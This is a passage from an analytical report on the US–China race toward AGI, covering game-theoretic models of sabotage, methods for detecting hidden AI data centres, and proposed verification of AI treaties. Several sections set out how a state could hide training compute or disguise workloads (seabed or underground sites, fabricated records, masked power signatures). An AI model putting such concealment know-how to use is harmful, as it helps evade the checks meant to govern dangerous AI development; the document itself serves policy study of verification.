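In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to study the same rivalry. In his first game, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other chooses. The equilibrium is therefore mutual sabotage, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation, which produces the highest economic growth.

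The payoffs below are invented to show the structure, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Sabotage gives the United States a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if China sabotages. China faces the same choice, so both states sabotage and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

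This result depends heavily on how much a state loses by attacking. If retaliation took more than one point from any state that attacked, each would do better to cooperate, whatever the other did. So the game shows how two rational governments could end up attacking each other's projects, but it can't establish that the United States and China are in that position.

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because players often cooperate more when they can punish a betrayal later. Repetition may help less when one side could win so completely that there is no later round. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last extension, where both countries face growing shared risks from misuse, proliferation and AI systems that don't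 do what their developers intend.

### When an attack would pay

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. A state attacks if

$$p \times s \times d \times V > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the rival's project would be decisive, $s$ is the chance that the attack works, and $d$ is the share of the loss that the resulting delay averts. $V$ is the loss the state fears if the project is decisive, and $C$ is the expected loss from retaliation. Without an attack, the expected loss is $pV$. An attack reduces that loss by a fraction $sd$ but adds $C$.

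If $p = 0.2$, $s = 0.5$ and $d = 0.3$, for example, their product is 0.03, so attacking is worthwhile only if the expected harm from retaliation is under 3% of the feared loss. The product is this small even though none of the three values is especially pessimistic. Of Mueller's approaches, protection lowers $s$ and $d$, threats raise $C$, and reassurance lowers $V$. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would mostly lower $d$.

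Intelligence changes $p$. Suppose one project in five would be decisive, and an intelligence service with 80% reliability raises the alarm over 80% of decisive projects and 20% of the others. $p$ then rises from 0.2 to 0.5 after an alarm and falls to about 0.06 without one. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of reliability, keeping $s$ and $d$ the same. Its last column assumes that retaliation would cause a loss equal to 5% of $V$.

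| Reliability | $p$ after an alarm | $p$ without an alarm | Highest $C$ worth risking after an alarm | Share of projects attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.0% of $V$ | 0% |
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.14 | 4.1% of $V$ | 0% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 7.5% of $V$ | 32% |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.01 | 12.4% of $V$ | 23% |

Better intelligence can lead to more attacks. With poor intelligence, this state is never confident enough to attack. At 80% reliability it attacks nearly a third of projects, and half of those would not have been decisive. At 95% it attacks fewer, and only about one in six of those would not have been decisive. A more frightened government would start from a higher $p$ and might attack on poor intelligence, or with no intelligence at all.

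Belief in a winner-take-all outcome raises $V$. Suppose the expected loss from retaliation is 10 points. A leader who thinks a rival's AGI would bring a serious but ordinary economic and military setback might put the loss at 100. An attack would then save only 3 points, and the leader would hold back. Another leader with the same intelligence and weapons might think the loser would be permanently at the winner's mercy and put the loss at 1,000. An attack would then save 30 points, more than the expected loss from retaliation.

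Against a nuclear power, $C$ includes the risk of nuclear war. If a leader thinks losing the race would be as bad as a nuclear war, the original values justify an attack only if it adds less than three percentage points to the chance of such a war, even if the attack has no other downside. The leader would accept a higher risk only if they thought that losing was worse than nuclear war or that the attack was more likely to help.

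Clark concludes from the RAND work that telling policymakers how powerful AI might become helps them prepare, but could also make them readier to attack. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He admits that the American government has little control over such claims, since companies and individuals have strong incentives to talk the technology up to attract investment.

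The inequality also treats an attack as a single choice with fixed odds. In practice a state could wait for better intelligence, at the risk that $s$ would fall as the rival improved its defences, or it could speed up its own project. An attack might persuade the rival to hide its work and hurry. It is also unclear whose beliefs count. Delaney's analysis treats the United States as a unified actor, but he notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI. Leaders also don't always choose well even with good information, which Mueller considers a large part of why major wars happen.

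More basically, the predictions of these models depend on what states are assumed to believe. Root chose the payoffs that make sabotage the better option, and Burdette and Demelash's finding about the highest odds depends on what leaders believe. Fearon mostly argues about what leaders ought to believe. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, striking first in war very rarely brings a real advantage, but states often think it would bring them a large one, so leaders may not see the matter as Fearon does. Analyzing the inequality cannot reveal the values that Washington or Beijing would assign to $p$ and $V$. CNAS observes that AGI guides China's AI community less than Silicon Valley's, which might point to a lower $V$ in Beijing, but China's leaders could revise that quickly if an American company seemed to be months from success.

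## Measuring whether AI sites can be located

*Superintelligence Strategy* claimed in 2025 that undeclared AI sites are easy to detect. Researchers have since tried to measure how much an outsider can find, mostly using commercial satellite images and public records. Nearly all the sites they studied belonged to owners who weren't hiding them.

### What gives a site away

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) names cooling equipment, which is hard to hide, as a key reason outsiders can find large sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* likewise calls data centres "costly to conceal". But a government might pay a lot to conceal a project it thought would decide its future.

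Epoch AI identifies data centres from above by looking for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling units usually look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, the generators stand in rows beside the building, and the substation is where the grid connection arrives. Warehouses and factories can resemble data centres, but this combination distinguishes a data centre from them. The features look different from country to country. An American substation looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, while in China a plain building often covers the substation.

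Satellite photographs show only the outside of a site, in daylight and clear weather. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can identify most features in images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less, but need pixels smaller than 30 centimetres to see the small fans on a chiller. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite have ten-metre pixels, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud. Thermal cameras might detect warm roofs, chillers and substations. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, but the Federation leaves how well it would work on data centres to future research.

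*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also assesses clues that don't require a view of the site. A data centre draws a lot of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night, so a utility's records could reveal it. Nearby sensors could pick up vibration from pumps and compressors, but they are only useful for confirming a suspicion about a particular place. Network traffic is of limited help because the chips in a training run exchange their enormous amounts of data over the site's internal network, which the operator can disconnect from the outside world.

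*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' sales records could also help expose a hidden one.

### Measuring a site once someone has found it

Epoch AI usually starts its searches with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or an entry in another database. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A spy agency looking for a secret site in a closed country might get no such tip, and it couldn't look up building permits online.

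The next step is to estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that it can predict a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

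The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, so a new set of sites would be a harder test. The error Epoch AI states is somewhat wider, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, and comes from additional analysis. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for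 cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The stated error applies only to sites that Epoch AI has already found, so it doesn't measure the share of sites that go unnoticed. Coverage is a better guide to that. When the database launched in November 2025, it had 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. That is impressive for a small organisation using mostly public sources. The missing compute isn't necessarily hidden, because the database focuses on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States.

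The ratio of compute to power can also change at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, using four types of Google chip. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Compute would grow about 4.5-fold and power 1.7-fold, with better chips accounting for the difference.

The Federation of American Scientists used images to check what companies said about two known sites. One was the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer, Khazna, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth in the right place. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel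 was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave a date of December 2026 for the initial phase.

An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, is more relevant to a search. It shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. An analyst who knew that a data centre was planned could recognise the start of one, but to anyone else the yards could have been for almost anything.

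The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Estimates of its power based on cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines there, although the Federation says xAI had permits for only 15. The company later removed some, and 12 were visible in October. Outside observers can evidently detect when a company breaks a rule about large outdoor equipment at a known site, but there is much less evidence that they can do so when nobody has told them where the site is.

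### Searching without an address

The Federation doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic, and it describes automated detection as mainly conceptual so far. Yet Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, had already built a data centre classifier in 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten rely heavily on its results. The classifier recognised all the data centres above 10 MW in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

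The classifier missed only four sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One was a small university cluster. Since no site in the sample fell between 3.2 and 10 MW, the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites Clymer tested, which affects how strong the evidence from a perfect score is. For example, if he tested 20 and the classifier detected them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres.

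That last number probably explains much of the apparent disagreement between Clymer and the Federation. Recognising a data centre in an image is much easier than searching a whole country for one, because almost every building is something else. Suppose a country has 20,000 large buildings, and five are hidden AI sites. A test that detects 95% of AI sites and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings would flag about 205 buildings. About five of those would be AI sites, so each flag would have only a 2.3% chance of being right.

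An analyst could then apply a second test, such as checking electricity use. The table assumes this test detects 90% of AI sites, wrongly flags 5% of other buildings, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. The last row shows the results of the image test alone if concealment reduces its detection rate to 50%.

| Method | Real sites flagged, on average | False alarms | Chance of flagging all five |
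|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 4.8 | 200 | 77% |
| Images, then electricity use | 4.3 | 10 | 46% |
| Images alone, against concealment | 2.5 | 200 | 3% |

The second test removes most of the false alarms but is more likely to miss at least one real site. That suits a state that wants to avoid bombing a hospital, but not one that needs to stop the whole project. Concealment weakens the search more, and the searcher might not notice because the total number of alarms would hardly change. Inspectors could visit 200 innocent buildings, but nobody could sensibly attack them.

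Software can also search records instead of images. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), a climate study, used a model trained on public disclosures about data centres. It treats sites without public evidence of AI use as unknown rather than as ordinary data centres, which is sensible because disclosures are sparse. The study presents the model as a way to pick out likelier AI sites and doesn't claim to identify them with certainty. A model of this kind may also miss secret sites, because it learns from sites that left public evidence and the operators of a secret site would try to leave none.

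### How far down detection works

Koopmanschap and Barten asked at what size the methods stop working. They reviewed eight proposals for controlling AI hardware by treaty and divided the work into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain manageable as less compute is needed for a violation, because inspectors or checks built into the chips would be dealing with known hardware. Finding hidden chips becomes harder because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of those to check.

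A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and would fit into roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Satellites can therefore identify such a site fairly well without the target's permission. Aircraft give a closer view but need access to the target's airspace, and obtaining electricity records requires the utility's cooperation.

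A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity use becomes less distinctive in the same way. Even at 10 MW, a data centre is one of many large electricity users. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that level, plus smelters, paper mills and chemical plants that also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing hundreds of MW. At 100 kW, millions of ordinary businesses are plausible candidates.

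Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that. They acknowledge that the figure comes from a single open-source analysis, Clymer's. One such study can show that sites of a given size are detectable, but not that smaller ones are undetectable, since intelligence agencies may have better methods and more effort might reveal smaller sites.

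Epoch AI has also found an exception well above the limit. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

The amount of compute that can go undetected will also grow. A site is dangerous because of its compute, but observers find it mostly by its heat, and chips keep producing more compute per watt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that compute per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about four times as much compute after three years. A satellite that still detected everything above 10 MW would then miss sites with up to about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

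### What an undetected site could train

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents that runs at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, using 16-bit numbers, performs

$$10{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. The last two numbers in the product are an H100's peak 16-bit operations per second and the seconds in 100 days. A site ten times as large would perform 3.4 × 10²⁶. With 8-bit numbers, both totals would double.

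The table uses the 16-bit speed to show how long sites of different sizes would take to reach some comparison points. Koopmanschap and Barten list the treaty limits, the amounts of training compute above which four of the proposals would ban a run.

| Comparison point | Operations | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest proposed limit | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
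| Next strictest limit | 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |
| Limit in the other two proposals | 10²⁷ | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Whether small hidden sites matter depends on what the searching state wants to prevent. Under the strictest limit, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the treaty in a month, and satellites would have little chance of finding it. A state that only wanted to stop a rival from training the world's most powerful model could worry much less about a site that needed four years to reproduce a model from 2025.

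A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reproduce Grok 4 in about five months, but it would still be small by the standards of the leading developers. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends continued. A developer could try to make up the difference by linking several hidden sites or finding more efficient methods. If such methods let a hidden site produce a dangerous AI system with far less compute, the comparison with today's training runs would be misleading.

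### Counting the chips that nobody can place

Another way to look for hidden sites is to count the chips that factories have made and subtract the ones whose owners are known. This is possible because few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

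Using Epoch AI's ownership data, they report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for and limit the largest hidden cluster to about that size.

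This bound is quite loose, because a million H100-class chips would be enough for one site on the scale of Colossus 2 or ten sites of 100,000 chips each. It also depends on a judgement about how many of the remaining 4.5 million chips investigators could trace, and nobody has yet traced them.

A more serious problem is that ownership records don't show where chips are. A government could secretly move chips out of a company that bought them legally without changing those records. Knowing that 1.12 million chips are somewhere in China is even less help to a state trying to find them. The count also depends on reliable production figures, which a state with its own chip industry could withhold or falsify.

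Chip accounting is probably more useful as a check on other methods. If investigators could account for all but 50,000 chips, they could rule out a hidden cluster of a million, provided they also confirmed that the chips were physically where the records listed them.

### Sites built to be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten find that deliberate concealment weakens every detection method. For example, an operator could generate its own electricity to stay out of the utility's records. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect hiding 100,000 to be difficult. They say that researchers have barely investigated concealment, so the range is very uncertain.

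This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that undeclared sites are easily detected. The claim is reasonable for an undisguised site with a million H100-equivalents, but it goes too far if "undeclared" includes sites a tenth of that size designed to escape notice. A defender of the claim could say that intelligence agencies have informers and intercepted messages as well as satellites. Those other sources may prove decisive, but the published studies haven't tested them.

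The sea is one possible hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing submarine cables can easily carry, and about 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Real projects are much smaller. Microsoft's best-known test pod, which spent two years off Orkney, held 864 servers and drew 240 kW.

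Repairs are the main obstacle to running a hidden AI cluster underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land often fix such faults by unplugging and reconnecting a part or cleaning a cable. The operator of an underwater site would need a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship, and the ships might reveal the site's location.

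Once the pods were running, though, they would be hard to detect. Teague and colleagues calculate that even a slow current of 0.17 metres per second could keep 200 MW of waste heat from warming the surface by more than 0.3°C, a change within natural variation in many places. Satellite photographs and radar can't detect equipment at the depth of existing pods, around 35 metres. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick this up, usually inside the target's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make the same sound.

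Construction would be much more visible. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, a group Teague and colleagues use as a guide to who could make the pods. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle power cables. Satellites can track the ships and monitor the shipyards, so a state would have a better chance of detecting the project before it went into the water, provided it was watching at the right time.

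Teague and colleagues consider underground sites more practical because technicians can walk in and replace parts. A state could use a mine or excavate a cavity, generate power on site and pass the construction off as mining or civil engineering. Seismic sensors can detect underground activity, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be nearby and that dampening the vibration could defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such methods alone may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. It also notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, so a hidden power supply may be possible. The site would still have to release its waste heat.

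The easiest way to disguise an AI site may be to put it in an ordinary industrial building, where chips could arrive in normal shipments and staff could come and go without attracting attention. Teague and colleagues think this would be easier to set up than an underwater or underground site, though perhaps easier to detect once it was running. A factory that already used a lot of power and cooling would be a particularly good place to hide one, since the equipment that analysts look for would have an innocent explanation. None of these studies measured how often analysts would miss a site like that. Clymer's perfect score on large data centres is little guide, because his classifier was designed to find buildings that resembled data centres.

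## Learning what a site is doing, with and without consent

A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out which it is doing, a state can spy on the site or persuade the owner's government to accept rules and checks. Spying doesn't require consent, but the checks that researchers have proposed would reveal much more if they worked and states agreed to them.

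### What the power supply gives away

Training makes a site's power use rise and fall about once a second, because the chips all compute together, which draws a lot of power, then exchange results, which draws less. Serving customers produces no such regular pattern, because requests start and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's main supply could detect the pattern. With at least two readings a second, their method detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

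The best disguise found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. These results are encouraging for such a simple instrument, but every power recording was simulated, not taken from a real data centre. The method also responds to loads that aren't training but have a similar cycle. A spy would still have to get the readings, perhaps from someone at the electricity company.

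A sensor closer to the chips can reveal more about what they are doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. From five seconds of current, their software could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it. They then disguised training in four ways. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, but an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The probe has to be inside the server room, so only inspectors or an extremely well-placed spy could use it.

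Knowing for certain whether a site is training a model or running inference would still leave out most of what a frightened government wants to know. A training run might produce only a slightly better chatbot. Inference could be part of an intelligence recursion, since much of the AI systems' work in one, such as writing code and planning experiments, would be inference. Judging by power use alone, that work might look like heavy demand for a customer service chatbot.

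### Spies, stolen files and published models

An intelligence service could learn more from people and files than from cables. An intercepted message might reveal that a company has started its largest training run, and a stolen plan could give the size and date of the next one. An insider could report what the researchers believe. Stolen weights would be even more useful, because the service's own experts could test the model for as long as they liked. But this information goes out of date quickly, and weights stolen in March, for example, wouldn't include anything the company discovered in June.

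AI projects employ so many people that leaks are a real danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker wrote with four colleagues in 2025, counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. If 200 people knew a secret and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. A government can limit how many people know the secret and watch them closely, and automation could reduce the number further. So human sources would probably be weakest during a recursion, when rivals would need them most.

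Baker and colleagues say national intelligence may be able to verify agreements without the other side's cooperation, but they call its effectiveness unclear. They also note that third parties would find its conclusions hard to check. A state that wanted to justify an attack might therefore have to expose its source to prove its case.

Published models are the easiest evidence to get. Anyone can test one, and the results show the minimum its developer can do. But the developer may have a better model that it hasn't released, and a dishonest developer could recognise the testers and show them something else. In their chapter on arms control in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that breakthroughs towards AGI will stay fairly visible because private companies lead the work and have commercial reasons to publicise it. That seems reasonable for products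 but less so for research methods, which companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

Algorithmic advances are the hardest to learn about. A better training method may fit on a few pages, needs no new building, and could let a modest site do what used to take a huge one. A spy who stole the pages would still not know whether the method works at full scale, and the developer might not know either until it had tried. This also makes it hard for anyone to judge how near a breakthrough is. Espionage can uncover what a company's researchers expect, but they may be wrong.

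### Declarations and the ways to cheat on them

Under an agreement, a site's owner has to make a claim that others can check. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, companies would declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and how they use them. They would also submit the model weights, data and code, using technology that stops inspectors from copying them.

A violator could lie about what a declared job was, or describe it honestly and hope that nobody noticed it broke the rules. It could also run undeclared jobs at a known site or a hidden one. A sensible violator would choose whichever option was least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at known sites but only 40% of those at hidden sites, the verification scheme would in practice catch about 40% of violations.

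Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use, combined with reruns of declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They also think the technical layers could probably be circumvented until much more research is done, while the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

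Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI reach a similar judgement in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Most of the approaches they review need years of research and development, but physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install security cameras that reveal any tampering, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses at nuclear sites. They could also check data centres for hidden rooms during construction.

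Cameras can show that the chips haven't moved, but not what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest a fairly simple way to restrict the computation, in which a group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data freely with one another but would have only a very slow connection to the outside. The connection could carry text for customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but wouldn't have to see any code. AI systems could still exchange text to do research on building better AI, though they would presumably need other chips for larger experiments.

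### Measuring and rerunning the declared work

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might seem able to reveal how much computing a site does. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the chip's settings and the numbers it processes. In an invented example, a site declares 50 units of work, and each unit could honestly use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. An inspector therefore has to accept any reading up to 60. If the declared work really used 40, the operator has 20 units of energy to spare, enough for 25 units of hidden work. In general, ignoring idle power and assuming that hidden work can be as efficient as declared work,

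$$\text{largest hidden work} = \frac{(r_{\max} - r_{\min}) \times D}{r_{\min}}$$

where $D$ is the declared work and $r$ is the energy per unit. If inspectors could narrow the range to between 0.8 and 0.84, the hidden work could be at most 2.5 units.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. With a power meter alone, they couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run faster with less precise numbers. The 116% is a deliberately pessimistic upper bound, but they also found a pattern of work that would hide at least 41%. Letting inspectors rerun the declared work under known conditions, along with other restrictions, lowered the upper bound to 5.9%.

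That sounds small, but frontier sites are enormous. If the same percentage applied to a site with a million H100-equivalents, the hidden work over 100 days could reach

$$0.059 \times 10^{6} \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 5 \times 10^{26}$$

operations, about as many as Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4. So energy accounting could plausibly stop a state from secretly running the world's largest training run at a declared site, but not from secretly repeating a large run from 2025.

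Reruns also test whether the declared work took place at all. Inspectors would pick random segments of a training run or random answers to customers and try to reproduce them. If a share $f$ of the segments is false, $n$ random reruns include at least one false segment with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 5% of segments were false, 60 reruns would include at least one false segment 95% of the time. But honest results don't always repeat exactly, and an operator might fabricate records that pass the test. The reruns also need a computing cluster that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

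Another approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and investigate anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 GPU. The software learned only from recordings of inference and idling. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The model in the test had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model.

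One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many monitors go off at once, as they presumably would during a large training run, but nobody has tested this yet.

The weak point is the recordings of permitted work, which inspectors make on the operator's own chips. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, the monitor keeps raising the alarm, which makes the mistake obvious. But Kimpson found that if the operator ran some training during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. In one test, this happened when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level.

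### Network taps and checks inside the chip

Network taps would log a sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors would compare with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the design is still only schematic. According to Baker and colleagues, taps that captured all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware next to the chips or packaged with them. The traffic would also have to be unencrypted, or the operator would have to share the key.

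The most complete record would come from the chips. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved basic software, which could then sign a certificate for each job confirming which code and data produced which model. Inspectors wouldn't have to infer what a site is doing from its power use or network traffic, but they would have to trust a chip that a rival physically controls and that one of its companies might have designed.

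The record so far gives little reason to trust security technologies of this kind. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. Companies often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart saw more promise in secure processors added alongside existing chips, and thought one version could be ready for retrofitting in under two years.

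### One false declaration

Suppose a company declares that a site with 100,000 chips spent 100 days serving customers, but it actually used a third of the chip time to train a banned model and invented customer records to account for that time. The table shows what each check might detect.

| Check | What it might reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Nothing wrong, since every chip is in place | Usable now |
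| Reruns of declared work | Invented answers that the declared model doesn't reproduce | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Power sensors | Signs of training among the inference | Tests on single chips and in simulation |
| Network taps | Traffic that serving customers can't explain | Design stage |
| Certificates from chips | A signed record of the training job | Needs more secure chips |
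| Whistleblowers and interviews | A witness, or staff whose accounts conflict | Usable now, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | A message or document about the run | Usable now, reliability unclear |

Reruns would be very effective against this lie. If a third of the records were false, ten random samples would include at least one false record 98% of the time. A more careful company would keep its records accurate and claim that the chips had worked slowly. Every rerun would then match, and inspectors would have to use the power sensors to show that the site had used more energy than the declared work required.

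A government facing this declaration today could expose it only with the checks that rely on people and intelligence. A state that can frighten employees into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews at once, so Baker and colleagues' description of the six layers as largely independent seems too hopeful for those two.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

States might refuse these checks even if they all worked. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but the same information may help the inspecting state attack its rival or copy its technology. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would benefit from one.

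Vaynman and Volpe assess AI by asking how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need deeper access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more when the technology is widely integrated. Nuclear technology is manageable because its uses are narrow, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the technology is widely integrated. Vaynman and Volpe expect that inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, so they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA.

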